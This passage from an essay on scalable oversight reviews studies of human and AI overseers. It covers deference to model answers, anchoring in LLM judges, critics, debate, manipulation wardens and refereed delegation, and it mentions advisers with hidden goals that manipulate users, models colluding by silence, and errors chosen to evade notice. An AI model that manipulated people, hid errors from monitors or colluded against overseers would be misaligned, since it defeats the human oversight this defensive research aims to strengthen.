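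Ten more people researched the same questions without seeing the model's answers. They averaged 73%, almost the same as the people who had seen them. Two of the ten got 43 and 42 of the 48 questions right, more than any of the 106 freelancers in the main experiment. Two others got only 24 and 28. The group was small and not randomly assigned, so its average is a rough guide. Luck might explain one very high score among ten people, but it is less likely to explain two.

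In the second study, ordinary researchers with 20 minutes and a search engine were about as accurate as the model without seeing its answer, so these overseers were hardly weaker than the system. If such a researcher's errors were independent of the model's, the two would agree on about 62% of questions and be right on 89% of those. The paper doesn't report how far the errors overlapped, so the true accuracy on agreed questions could be lower. But the people who saw the answer first seem to have lost most of whatever independent judgment they had. Their scores were also much closer together than those of the group that didn't see it, which would be expected if most of them followed the model on most questions.

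Doing their own research made the freelancers more confident in the model's answer on average, even when that answer was wrong. This also happened in the second wave, when the researchers added a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer. The freelancers moved less toward the model's answer when it was wrong, so they learned something from their research about whether it was right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have grown more confident whenever they confirmed any of the model's claims, including claims that had no bearing on the conclusion.

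One of the Lojban questions shows how that could happen. Participants had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." In its explanation, the model translated the opening words, *ca lo mronunsla mi*, as "At the funeral, I". Someone could spend ten minutes confirming this and feel that the explanation was proving correct. But both proposed translations begin with those words, so confirming their meaning doesn't help to show which translation is better. The two sentences differ only in one word, *klaku* in the first and *krixa* in the second, so the useful search is for the meanings of those two words.

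The health officer can make the same mistake. She might check that the analysis lists the right streets, number of patients and well depth. A wrong analysis would very probably get these right too, so the likelihood ratio of each check is close to 1, however reassuring it feels. Before making a check, she should ask whether its result would differ if the conclusion were false.

### Gains from what people already know

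An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk to a language model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. This held on MMLU, the academic test described earlier, and on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the model had helped.

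Recchia and colleagues obtained the data and found that, on MMLU, people did worse when they talked to the model for longer. Conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 messages from the person, while those that ended in a wrong one averaged 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest, which would fit this pattern and take no skill at judging the model's arguments.

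Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions and accepts a model's answers to the other 80. The model alone answers 75 of the 100 correctly, and five of its 25 errors are on questions she knows. She corrects those five, so together they score 80, better than either could alone. If a newer model has learned those five facts and scores 80 by itself, she no longer adds anything to the score, even though she knows as much as before.

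The pattern in the conversations doesn't prove that people worked this way, because hard questions probably lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers whatever strategy people follow. On QuALITY, length and accuracy were unrelated, so the gain there needs another explanation. People may have brought different reading skills to the passages. But if people did work this way, that would explain why the gain disappeared in the 2025 studies, whose questions came from fields that few participants knew anything about.

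A much larger body of experiments had similar results. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), whose meta-analysis Recchia and colleagues summarize, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Combinations of people and AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, although the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no clear effect in either direction. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses came mostly in tasks that required a decision, as an overseer's task does.

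### Earlier verdicts shown to AI judges

The overseer may be another model, and developers increasingly use language models to score outputs, filter content and decide when a draft is good enough. The software often leaves an earlier judge's verdict in the text these models read. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether seeing that verdict affects the new one. Anchoring is the tendency of a number seen earlier to influence a later judgment. In the classic demonstration by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The group that saw 10 estimated 25%, and the group that saw 65 estimated 45%.

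Kapetanovic and colleagues asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the models were told that the text was a revision and that it had earlier received a failing score. The researchers had picked that score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about quality. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by an average of 0.7 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. The scores of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, barely changed. The average effect was weakest for reviews of computer code.

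On one creative writing task the researchers examined closely, GPT-4.1 marked the text down by about the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. For that judge and that text, whether there was a failing score seems to have mattered far more than how low it was.

A second experiment used real decisions from a company that had used a small model to sort messaging campaigns into three classes by how well they complied with the rules. People later gave 441 of the campaigns correct labels, and the small model had been wrong on 222 of them. When GPT-4.1 judged those 222 afresh, it corrected 48. When it also saw the old wrong label and a note that this was a further attempt, it corrected only 25. Telling it only that the case was a revision had no such effect. The small model had sorted the other 219 campaigns correctly, and the researchers attached a wrong label to these. GPT-4.1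 had been right on 167 of them without the label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of those 167 (10.18%).

These results show that the second verdict was not independent of the first, but they don't show that GPT-4.1 was unreasonable to be swayed. The small model was right about half the time on a three-way choice, so its label would ordinarily be some evidence of the right answer, but the only labels GPT-4.1 saw in the experiment were wrong. Fresh review did no better overall. When GPT-4.1 saw no label, it corrected 48 of the small model's errors but got 52 of its correct cases wrong, so it was right on 215 campaigns, compared with the small model's 219. The harm comes from counting two verdicts as separate checks when the second partly copies the first.

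Telling the judge to ignore the earlier verdict helped on one task but not on another. In the compliance task, this warning removed the average loss of accuracy from planted labels, and only 7 of 163 correct judgments switched to the planted answer. But when Kapetanovic and colleagues tried a warning on one numerical scoring task, scores fell as far as they had without it, and telling the judge to reason step by step made them fall further. Removing the earlier verdict from the text is simpler and more reliable than either instruction.

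### Judging before seeing the answer

A human overseer can protect herself in the same way, by forming a view before she looks at the system's answer, but this helps only if she has put some work into that view. Participants in both of the 2025 studies recorded a probability before they saw anything from the model, and this did little to stop them from deferring to it. In the earlier study, their first guesses were right only 55% of the time, so they had no strong reason to stick to them.

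The ten researchers who never saw the model's answers did that work, but nobody then showed them the answers and asked them to reconsider. An experiment that did so would directly test the most promising arrangement, in which the overseer researches the question, records her conclusion, then reads the system's output and treats any disagreement as evidence whose strength is known. If she changed her mind, both verdicts would be on record, and someone could later count how often each was right.

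In the well case, the officer might spend a morning on the patient list before she opens the sixty-page analysis. She could note when people fell ill, which households used the well, and what pattern she would expect if the well were contaminated. If the analysis then contradicts her notes, she knows which points to check. If she reads the analysis first, she will probably see the patient list as the system presents it.

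It may be impossible to keep a system's answer from an overseer. Recchia and colleagues point out that overseers can often guess it, and their guess may bias them as much as the answer itself. They give the example of an evaluator who has to decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human goals. Hiding the output from her would make no difference, because she knows that the model will say yes and that it is usually right about other things, and she may work for a company that would welcome the answer.

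Whether the overseer reviews the evidence before or after seeing the AI's answer also matters less as the capability gap grows. An officer who can't analyze an outbreak has no independent judgment for the answer to bias, and the notes she takes during a morning with the patient list won't help her predict anything. She can either accept the answer or find some part of it that she can test.

### Recommendations with citations

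*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which people could test the parts that mattered. A default judgment is a ruling for the party that sued, made because the other side never responded. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County handles up to 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt cases each year, and its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases where the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and that the court should have reduced the amount in 10%.

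They then built an assistant that checks each legal requirement in turn. It retrieves the relevant pages of the file, and GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, copies out the passages that bear on the requirement. The software looks for each passage in the original document and discards any it can't find. After this check, the model recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation and a link to the highlighted page.

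In one trial, 66 law students trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers chose at random which students had the assistant. Those who had it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 26% less time. The largest relative improvement was on the charge-off balance, the amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt. Accuracy there rose from 86% to 95%, and errors fell by 62%.

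The published rates imply that students without the assistant made about 29 errors on the charge-off balance in 204 reviews, and students with it made 11. Nearly all of the difference came from filings that met the requirement but that unaided students wrongly judged defective. The assistant helped students find evidence they would otherwise have missed. Of the 14 filings that were defective on this point, students caught 11 without help and 12 with it. On another requirement, that the creditor must not ask for more than the original complaint did, the assistant led students to reject more filings. They caught 17 of 18 defective requests instead of 11, but also rejected slightly more of the valid ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

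The figure of 62% compares students who had help with students who had none. By that measure the first study by Recchia and colleagues was a success as well, since questioning the model cut errors by more than a third. Against plain acceptance, the court result is much more modest:

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
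| Charge-off balance | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of title | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Amount requested matches complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, including two easy ones left out of the table. Worledge and colleagues did not show that this advantage was statistically significant. Even so, the students avoided the loss that Recchia and colleagues found in their first study and caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly.

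Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The court assistant's citations let a student settle a question by reading a highlighted line, whereas the freelancers had an explanation with no sources and had to work out what to search for. The students also knew roughly what a sworn declaration should contain, and they had a checklist that broke each case into small questions. The freelancers had no comparable introduction to surgery or Lojban. The trial had no group that received recommendations without citations, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the citations.

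It probably helped that the reviewers were nearly as able as the system, but the freelancers' experience shows that this isn't enough. The freelancers could also nearly match the model when they worked alone, yet they gained nothing from having both its answer and their own research. They seem to have lacked a quick way to tell whether a particular part of the answer was wrong.

Citations are of limited use for checking the chain of title, which is complete only if the documents account for every sale of the debt from the original lender to the company now suing. A quotation can prove that one sale took place, but not that there were no others. Six cases had a defect of this kind, and students caught three of them whether or not they had the assistant. Six cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, but a tool built on quotation would be expected to miss this kind of error.

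The trial's conditions were also easier than the court's. Students had more than twice as long as court staff, and they used the assistant on only one occasion, before they had time to become complacent. Court staff already lean heavily toward acceptance. In a sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none on these grounds, though six had major defects. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court, which should show whether reviewers keep opening the highlighted pages after seeing the assistant be right a few hundred times.

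### When checking is easier than producing

People who are hopeful about weaker overseers often assume that checking an answer is easier than producing one, and for some tasks it clearly is. Finding the date of a debtor's last payment may mean searching through about 55 pages, the average length of the court files, while confirming a date on a cited page takes a few seconds. Worledge and colleagues saw the clearest time savings on requirements where students had to search many pages for a specific fact. They suggest that developers who want similar gains look for tasks in which people can verify an answer faster than they can find it.

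Asking a language model whether an answer is correct is easy, but it can work much worse than having the model do the task itself. Gorbett and Jana, whose measure of one model's surprise at another's answer appeared in the previous section, also tested two more obvious methods. In one, they showed the second model an answer and asked whether it was correct. In the other, they had the second model answer the question itself and checked whether the two answers matched. They compared the methods on pairs in which the second model was clearly more accurate, using the same score as before, on which guessing earns 0.5.

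| Method | Academic questions (MMLU) | Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the answer is correct | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Measure surprise at the answer | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Answer afresh and compare | 0.76 | 0.90 |

On the arithmetic problems, answering afresh worked far better than either way of inspecting the answer already given. But it works when the overseer's own answer is usually right, so it is the method a weaker overseer can least rely on. Larger models than these may be much better at judging an answer directly.

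Spotting an error can be harder than avoiding it, as computer programming shows. According to Recchia and colleagues, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that language models often fail to show that a subtly wrong program is wrong, even for problems they can solve correctly from scratch. Showing this requires finding an input on which the program fails. For example, a program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so ordinary tests will pass, but it fails for 1900 and 2100. A programmer could write a correct version by calling a standard calendar function without ever thinking about those two years, so being able to write it would not help her find the flaw in the other program.

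So the relative difficulty depends on what the overseer has to establish. She can often easily confirm that something exists once she knows where it is, such as a payment date on a cited page or an input that makes a program fail. Confirming that nothing is missing, such as an unrecorded sale of a debt, is harder. An output can contain both kinds of claim. The analysis of the well may include the date the pump was repaired, which the officer can check against the maintenance log in a minute. It may also include the claim that no other source of infection fits the pattern of cases, which she could check only by thinking of the other sources herself.

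A more able system makes this harder, because more of its outputs will rest on claims that the overseer couldn't have thought to question. If the system has overlooked a contaminated batch of ice from a local shop, the officer could confirm the error with a phone call, but she has no reason to call the shop until someone else mentions the ice.

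## Accepting an output unless a challenger shows an error

In a challenge procedure, the officer provisionally accepts the system's output and invites objections. A challenger, who may be a person or another model, must name a specific error, such as overlooking the ice. The system may reply, perhaps by showing that most of the patients had bought no ice. The officer then decides only whether the alleged error is real and whether it affects the conclusion. If she upholds the challenge, she sets the output aside; otherwise, it stands.

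Ruling only on the alleged error saves her a lot of work. She can phone the shop and ask a few households what they bought without judging the rest of the sixty pages. It also stops her from overturning the analysis because of her own vague worry, which is often weaker evidence than it feels. But any error that nobody points out will stand.

The error also has to affect the conclusion. An analysis can misstate the depth of the well and still be right about the contamination. In a useful challenge, the challenger therefore states where the error is, how the conclusion would change without it, and what evidence would settle the point.

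### What challenges gain and lose

The procedure corrects a wrong output when the challenger finds the error and the officer upholds the challenge. It spoils a right output when the challenger raises a false objection and she upholds that. If p is again the probability that an output is right, the change in accuracy is:

(1 − p) × (chance of finding an error and upholding the challenge) − p × (chance of raising a false challenge and upholding it)

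Suppose the challenger objects to 60% of wrong outputs and the officer upholds 80% of those objections. The challenger also objects to 20% of right outputs, and the officer upholds 10% of those objections. If p is 0.9, then 100 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the procedure corrects 48 of them. It also makes 18 of the 900 right outputs wrong, so accuracy rises by 3.0 percentage points.

If the system improves until p is 0.97, the same challenger and officer fix about 14 wrong outputs and spoil about 19 right ones. Their review now lowers accuracy by 0.5 points, although neither of them has become worse at the job. The challenger has fewer errors to find and more right outputs to object to, so only 18 of the 212 challenges the officer hears point to a real error.

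In the threshold formula, an upheld challenge here has a likelihood ratio of 0.48/0.02, or 24, which justifies overturning an output only if the system is right less than 96% of the time. For a more accurate system, the officer needs a stricter test, such as upholding a challenge only when a document or a repeated calculation contradicts the analysis. Suppose she then upholds 50% of genuine challenges and 2% of false ones. At p = 0.9 the gain is 2.6 points, slightly less than before, because she dismisses more genuine challenges. At p = 0.97 she gains 0.5 points instead of losing 0.5.

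These figures assume that upholding a challenge replaces the wrong answer with the right one, as when a question has only two answers. If the officer can only withhold the output, the original test at p = 0.97 still raises the accuracy of what she releases to 98.4%. She would withhold about 19 right outputs to stop 14 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a false acceptance does at least a third more harm than a false rejection.

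A weaker overseer has more trouble telling genuine challenges from false ones. If the officer upheld half of each, her rulings would add nothing to the challenger's judgment. An upheld challenge would have a likelihood ratio of 3, so the procedure would lower accuracy whenever the system was right more than 75% of the time. The next section covers how to narrow a dispute to a point that such an overseer can judge.

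### Opponents who must object and critics who invent faults

Some earlier experiments show how false challenges can offset the gain. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Pro argue to other models, most of them weaker, about two-choice questions. In open consultancy, where Gemini chose which answer to defend, it chose correctly on 88% of questions where only it could read the source article, and on 84% of text questions where the judge had the same information. Gemini convinced the judges about as easily when it chose wrongly as when it chose correctly.

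In open debate, an equally able opponent argued for the other answer. Judges then rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones. Right choices outnumbered wrong ones by at least five to one on these questions, so rejecting slightly more of the right choices could cancel the benefit of rejecting many more of the wrong ones. On questions with a hidden article, judges were less accurate overall in open debate than in open consultancy. On the other questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both, while weaker judges were less accurate in debate.

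The opponent in these debates had to object to every answer, so the judge learned nothing from the fact that it objected. An objection is more informative when the challenger can stay silent, but the challenger may still invent faults. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 at OpenAI to criticize code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs so that they would know where the errors were. The critic caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers typically spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code.

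The critic also reported imaginary bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include both real and false bugs. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the length of the critiques, but did not know which balance between real and false bugs would be best for training. For a challenge procedure, the arithmetic above suggests that the balance should depend on the system's error rate. A critic should list many possible faults if the system is often wrong, but only those with strong grounds if the system is reliable.

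When contractors could delete or edit the critic's comments before submitting a review, they caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones. The officer could likewise have an assistant discard objections that misquote the analysis before she hears the rest.

In another test, the critic examined ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of them on subjects other than code. When it alleged a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again, and in 24% of cases they lowered the rating substantially. In the other 76%, the objection was minor or wrong. Without a critique, a second reviewer gave a "flawless" answer a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison favors the critic because the 24% figure covers only answers it had objected to, but it shows that the critic could find serious problems in work a person had already approved.

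### A critic free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested an arrangement closer to a challenge procedure. One model wrote a solution, and a second copy of that model decided whether to agree with it. Both then argued for their positions before a weaker judge, who could see the problem and the solution. In a comparison condition, the judge heard only the model that wrote the solution, as in open consultancy. The tasks were 976 programming problems, with hidden tests to show whether a solution was right, and the 120 grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

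The judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Answering model and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Wrong answers endorsed, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% |
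| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 points | 13.5% → 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points | 13.3% → 14.9% |

The first three gains were statistically significant and the last two changes were not. In the three successful pairings, judges endorsed fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. The size of the gain depended partly on the instructions. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0, because the judge scored higher without a critic than it had under the original prompt.

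The published rates also suggest that such a procedure might do more harm than good with a more reliable system. In the first pairing, the judge who heard the critic rejected about 67% of wrong answers and 4.6% of right ones. At those rates, if both kinds of error are equally bad, the rejections do more good than harm only when the answering model is right less than about 94% of the time. The model was right on 74% of these problems.

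Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success. The critic must tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does when it sees only the answer. The judge must also treat the criticism as a claim to check rather than testimony to summarize. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two.

One programming task was to build a tree, a branching diagram of *n* points, whose branch sizes added up to a requested total. The program rejected totals below *n*. The judge first reviewed it without a critic, retraced the sample cases and approved it. The critic then argued that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. The judge confirmed this independently and tried a case that neither debater had mentioned, with three points and a total of three. The smallest possible total for three points is five, so the program was wrong.

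The judge gpt-oss-20B, by contrast, dismissed another critic's correct objection, that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge replied with a table listing a special rule for zero that the program did not contain, and approved the program with 99% confidence. Elasky and colleagues had a model review samples of the judges' correct verdicts. In the samples from gpt-oss-20B, the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one. In the three successful pairings, the judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the correct verdicts they gave after hearing a critic.

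Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and because the two conditions failed together, the experiment can't show whether meeting one would have been enough. It does count against the simpler test of whether the stronger model is better at judging solutions than at producing them. The stronger model passed that test in all five pairings, including the two where the critic failed, so an overseer relying on the test would have expected every critic to help.

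A weaker judge therefore has mixed effects. When the researchers replaced the judge in the first pairing with a model as large as the critic, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the new judge could find more of the errors alone. A weaker overseer can gain more from a good critic, as long as she can still check its claims. In the well case, the officer might meet both conditions for an objection about ice but not for one about the statistical model.

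### Whether the system should reply

The replies in this experiment made no measurable difference, though courts would think it unfair to rule on a challenge without hearing the other side. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening verdict scored about the same as those who saw the full exchange, and their decisions matched in 94% to 99% of cases. In the first pairing, the extra speeches nearly tripled the cost per problem, from about two cents to six. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one.

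A reply may still be useful when false challenges are common. On one puzzle, the critic worked out the right answer but misread the solution, claiming that a row of sixes contained a seven. The author quoted the row again, and the critic repeated its mistake. A judge could settle that dispute by looking at the row. But the critics in the successful pairings objected to at most 5% of right answers, which left few false challenges to rebut. An officer whose challengers object to 20% of right outputs might gain more from reading the system's reply.

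The same experiment gives a reason to confine the overseer to errors that a challenger has alleged. On one programming problem, the author and the critic both correctly said the program worked. The judge overruled them, concluding that the program could overwrite the wrong item in a list, but the line just above the supposed fault prevented that. Under a challenge procedure, the judge would have accepted the program because nobody had challenged it.

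The judge had made this mistake despite instructions to mark a program wrong only if it could give a concrete input on which the program failed, and to lean toward approval when in doubt. Removing these instructions, along with others that told the judge to be skeptical, helped Qwen3.5-35B when there was no critic but made gpt-oss-20B worse in most conditions. An officer who delegates rulings to a model can't assume that it applies the threshold she wrote down, so she has to measure how often it upholds genuine challenges and how often it upholds false ones.

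The officer also needs a clear definition of an error. On BigCodeBench, another set of programming problems, Elasky and colleagues found at least one flaw in the instructions or tests for 646 of 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both ends, which for January 1 to January 10 means ten entries, but the test accepted only nine. A critic could truthfully say that a sensible program would fail the test, and the judge would have to decide whether that made the program wrong. The officer should decide beforehand whether "safe" means that the well did not cause this outbreak or that it meets the legal limits for bacteria.

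### Warnings from a weaker model

The critics above were as able as the model they criticized, but a less able challenger can also help. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) studied an advisory model that watches a person's conversation with an AI system and privately warns the person about manipulation. The advisory model can't block anything, and the person makes the final decision.

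In one experiment, 120 people made decisions such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, with advice from an AI system. In half of the conversations, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as steering the person toward a fund with high fees. It succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one, although the warden was an older and weaker model than the adviser. In simulations with models in place of people, advisers with hidden goals succeeded 34.7% of the time with no warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the adviser.

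The warnings also made people distrust honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. In hiring conversations, for example, the warden sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths for steering. If giving in to a manipulative adviser and ignoring an honest one do equal harm, a warden helps overall only when more than about 20% of advisers are adversarial. If giving in is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 2.4%.

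The officer could use a warden if she questioned the system about the well and worried that it was pushing her toward one conclusion. But Wachowiak and colleagues tested whether a warden protects against manipulation, not whether it catches honest mistakes. If the system had overlooked the ice by mistake, it might say nothing that a warden would flag.

### Who may challenge, and for what reward

A challenge procedure works best when it is open to people who have information the system lacks. A resident may know that her family fell ill without drinking from the well, and the shop's owner may know that his ice machine broke down. Shavell's argument for a right of appeal applies to people like them. A rival model may have no such information, but it can read all sixty pages in a few minutes, a task that a human reader might find tedious.

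Rewards and penalties affect which objections reach the officer. If a challenger receives a reward R for winning and pays a penalty F for losing, a challenge is profitable on average when its chance of success exceeds F/(R + F). With a reward of $300 and a penalty of $100, that threshold is 25%. Raising the penalty to $600 raises it to 67%. With no penalty, a challenger loses nothing by objecting to every output. In the earlier example, if the challenger objected to every right output and the officer still upheld 10% of those objections, the procedure would spoil 9% of all outputs at p = 0.9 and correct only 4.8%.

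Penalties don't suit residents, who may have good information but little money to risk. The officer could let them object for free and charge only professional challengers or companies that submit objections written by models.

The reward must also pay for searches that find nothing. At the earlier rates, a challenger who examines an output has a 4.8% chance of finding an error and winning when p is 0.9. If each examination costs $40, the reward has to be about $830 for the winnings from genuine challenges to cover that cost. At p = 0.97, the chance is 1.4% and the reward has to be about $2,800. If the reward stays the same as the system improves, people will eventually stop examining outputs.

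Training can create another danger when the challenger is an AI model. If developers reward the model whenever the officer upholds its objection, they train it to persuade her, and false objections that she can't detect will get the same reward as genuine ones. They could instead reward objections that later prove correct, for example when new water samples confirm them, but many outputs are never tested this way.

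### Time limits and reversibility

A deadline for challenges provides finality, which courts also value. The best length depends on how quickly challengers find errors and on the burden of waiting. Suppose challengers find 50% of errors within three days and 60% within a week, and the officer keeps each well shut until the deadline. Across 100 wells, extending the deadline from three days to seven adds 400 days of hauling water. If p = 0.9 and the officer upholds 80% of genuine challenges, the extension stops 0.8 more wrong outputs, so it is worthwhile only if stopping one wrong output is worth at least 500 days of hauling water. At p = 0.97 the threshold rises to about 1,700 days, which supports a shorter deadline for a more accurate system.

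She could instead open the well at once and close it if a challenge succeeds. Nobody then hauls water unnecessarily while challengers look for errors, but a late challenge can't help people who have already fallen ill. In the original example at p = 0.9, the procedure corrects 48 outputs in 1,000 and spoils 18. If successful challenges come so late that they prevent only a third of the harm, the 48 corrections do as much good as 16 timely ones, and the procedure does more harm than good.

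Different uses of the same output can therefore have different deadlines for challenges. The officer might open the well for washing immediately, wait three days before letting people drink from it, and wait a month before filling in the backup well, because she couldn't undo that. A programmer can accept an AI system's code quickly and leave it open to challenge for a long time, because she can usually restore the previous version. But if the code deletes customer records, she should allow time for challenges before she runs it.

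Reversing an output also means finding the decisions that relied on it. If the county used the analysis to approve three other wells, a successful challenge should reopen those approvals too. The county can do this if it records which outputs each decision relied on. Some challenges will depend on evidence that did not exist before the deadline, such as a new cluster of illness, and the officer should not reject them for being late. She can keep the benefit of a deadline by refusing late challenges that only reargue the old evidence.

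### What silence means

When the deadline passes with no objection, the officer may take this as a sign that the analysis is right. The strength of that sign depends on how much more likely silence is when the output is right than when it is wrong. The challenger in the earlier example stays silent on 80% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones, so silence has a likelihood ratio of 2 in the output's favor and raises the probability that the output is right from 90% to 94.7%. If that challenger reads only one output in ten, and the officer doesn't know which, silence raises the probability only to 90.4%.

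The experiment by Elasky and colleagues gives real values for critics who examined every answer:

| Answering model and critic | Wrong answers the critic objected to | Right answers the critic objected to | Answers right overall | Answers right when the critic agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 1% | 63% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 3% | 61% | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 73% | 5% | 74% | 91% |
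| gpt-oss-120B | 47% | 4% | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 63% | 16% | 65% | 81% |

In every pairing, the critic's agreement was some evidence that the answer was correct, even though the critic was a copy of the model that wrote it. But about a quarter of the answers that Claude Opus 4.6 approved as a critic were wrong.

A challenger's silence is good evidence that an output is correct only if the challenger was able to find an error, had a reason to look for it and report it, and was independent of the system. Independence includes having different blind spots and different aims. A second model with the same training may also fail to think of the ice. A model that shares the system's hidden goals might notice the error and say nothing, so its silence would be worthless as evidence however capable it was.

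Objections can also disappear during discussion. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models gave different answers and exactly one was right. When the models debated, weak judges chose the right answer 49.2% of the time on average. When the models instead worked together to find the source of their disagreement, and either could change its answer, the judges' accuracy rose to 62.1%. Always following the more accurate model of each pair would have scored 64.6% without any discussion.

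The two models ended in agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 605 of the 607 answers on which they agreed. That judge therefore added almost nothing, and the overall accuracy implies that the agreed answer was wrong nearly two times in five. In each of those cases, one model had started with the right answer and given it up. An overseer who saw only the final agreement would not know that there had been an objection. Jiang and colleagues also assumed that both models were honestly trying to find the truth, and a persuasive model with other aims could talk a challenger out of more objections. The officer should ask each challenger to record an objection before discussing it with the system, and she should be able to see any they later withdrew.

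An overseer can test whether a lack of challenges is evidence that an output is sound by planting errors, as contractors did for McAleese and colleagues. If she plants one error in each of 20 sound analyses, such as a changed date or a missing group of patients, and the challengers report 12, she has a rough estimate of how often they would catch a similar error. If they report none, probably nobody is reading the analyses. McAleese and colleagues warn that the bugs people insert differ from those models make naturally. The difference would be greater for a system that chose its errors to escape notice.

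## Narrowing a dispute to a step the overseer can judge

A challenger may find a real error that the health officer can't judge. Suppose a second model reports that the analysis miscalculated the infection rates, the system disputes this, and each produces different figures from a long computation. The officer can't repeat the computation, but she may not need to. If both models started from the same data and followed the same instructions, there must be a first step where their results differ, and checking that step will show her which model made the error.

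### Halving a disputed computation

Suppose two clerks add the same 16 water-meter readings in order, and one gets 412 while the other gets 415. The officer asks each for the running total after eight readings, and both say 203. After 12 readings their totals are 309 and 312. After ten they both have 251, and after 11 they have 279 and 282. The officer looks up the eleventh reading, which is 28, adds it to 251, and finds that 279 is right. She has settled the dispute with four questions and one addition, without adding all 16 readings herself.

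Computer scientists call this refereed delegation. Each question halves the stretch of work in dispute, so a computation of 2^30 steps, just over a billion, needs about 30 questions. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) describes a widely used version by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum. The two parties can't send the computer's whole memory at every question, so they send a hash, a short value that in practice changes whenever any part of the memory does. When one step remains, one party supplies the few pieces of memory that the step uses, with proof that they match the agreed hash. The referee then runs the step herself.

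An honest party always wins such a dispute. It reports the correct fingerprint every time, so the parties can agree only on a correct starting point for the disputed step, and the referee's own result for that step will match the honest party's. She reviews only that step afresh and defers on a billion others. The outcome hardly depends on how much more computing power the parties have than she does, or on how persuasive they are.

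Some blockchains, which are shared ledgers kept by many computers, use this procedure to settle challenges. One computer posts a result, which stands unless another party disputes it within a time limit. An attacker could post a thousand false results under different names and exhaust an honest party that had to dispute them one at a time. Nehab and Teixeira designed a tournament in which the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of false claims, so a thousand false claims would take about ten rounds. Someone running thousands of copies of an AI model could flood an overseer with rival answers in the same way.

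### Disputes over training a model

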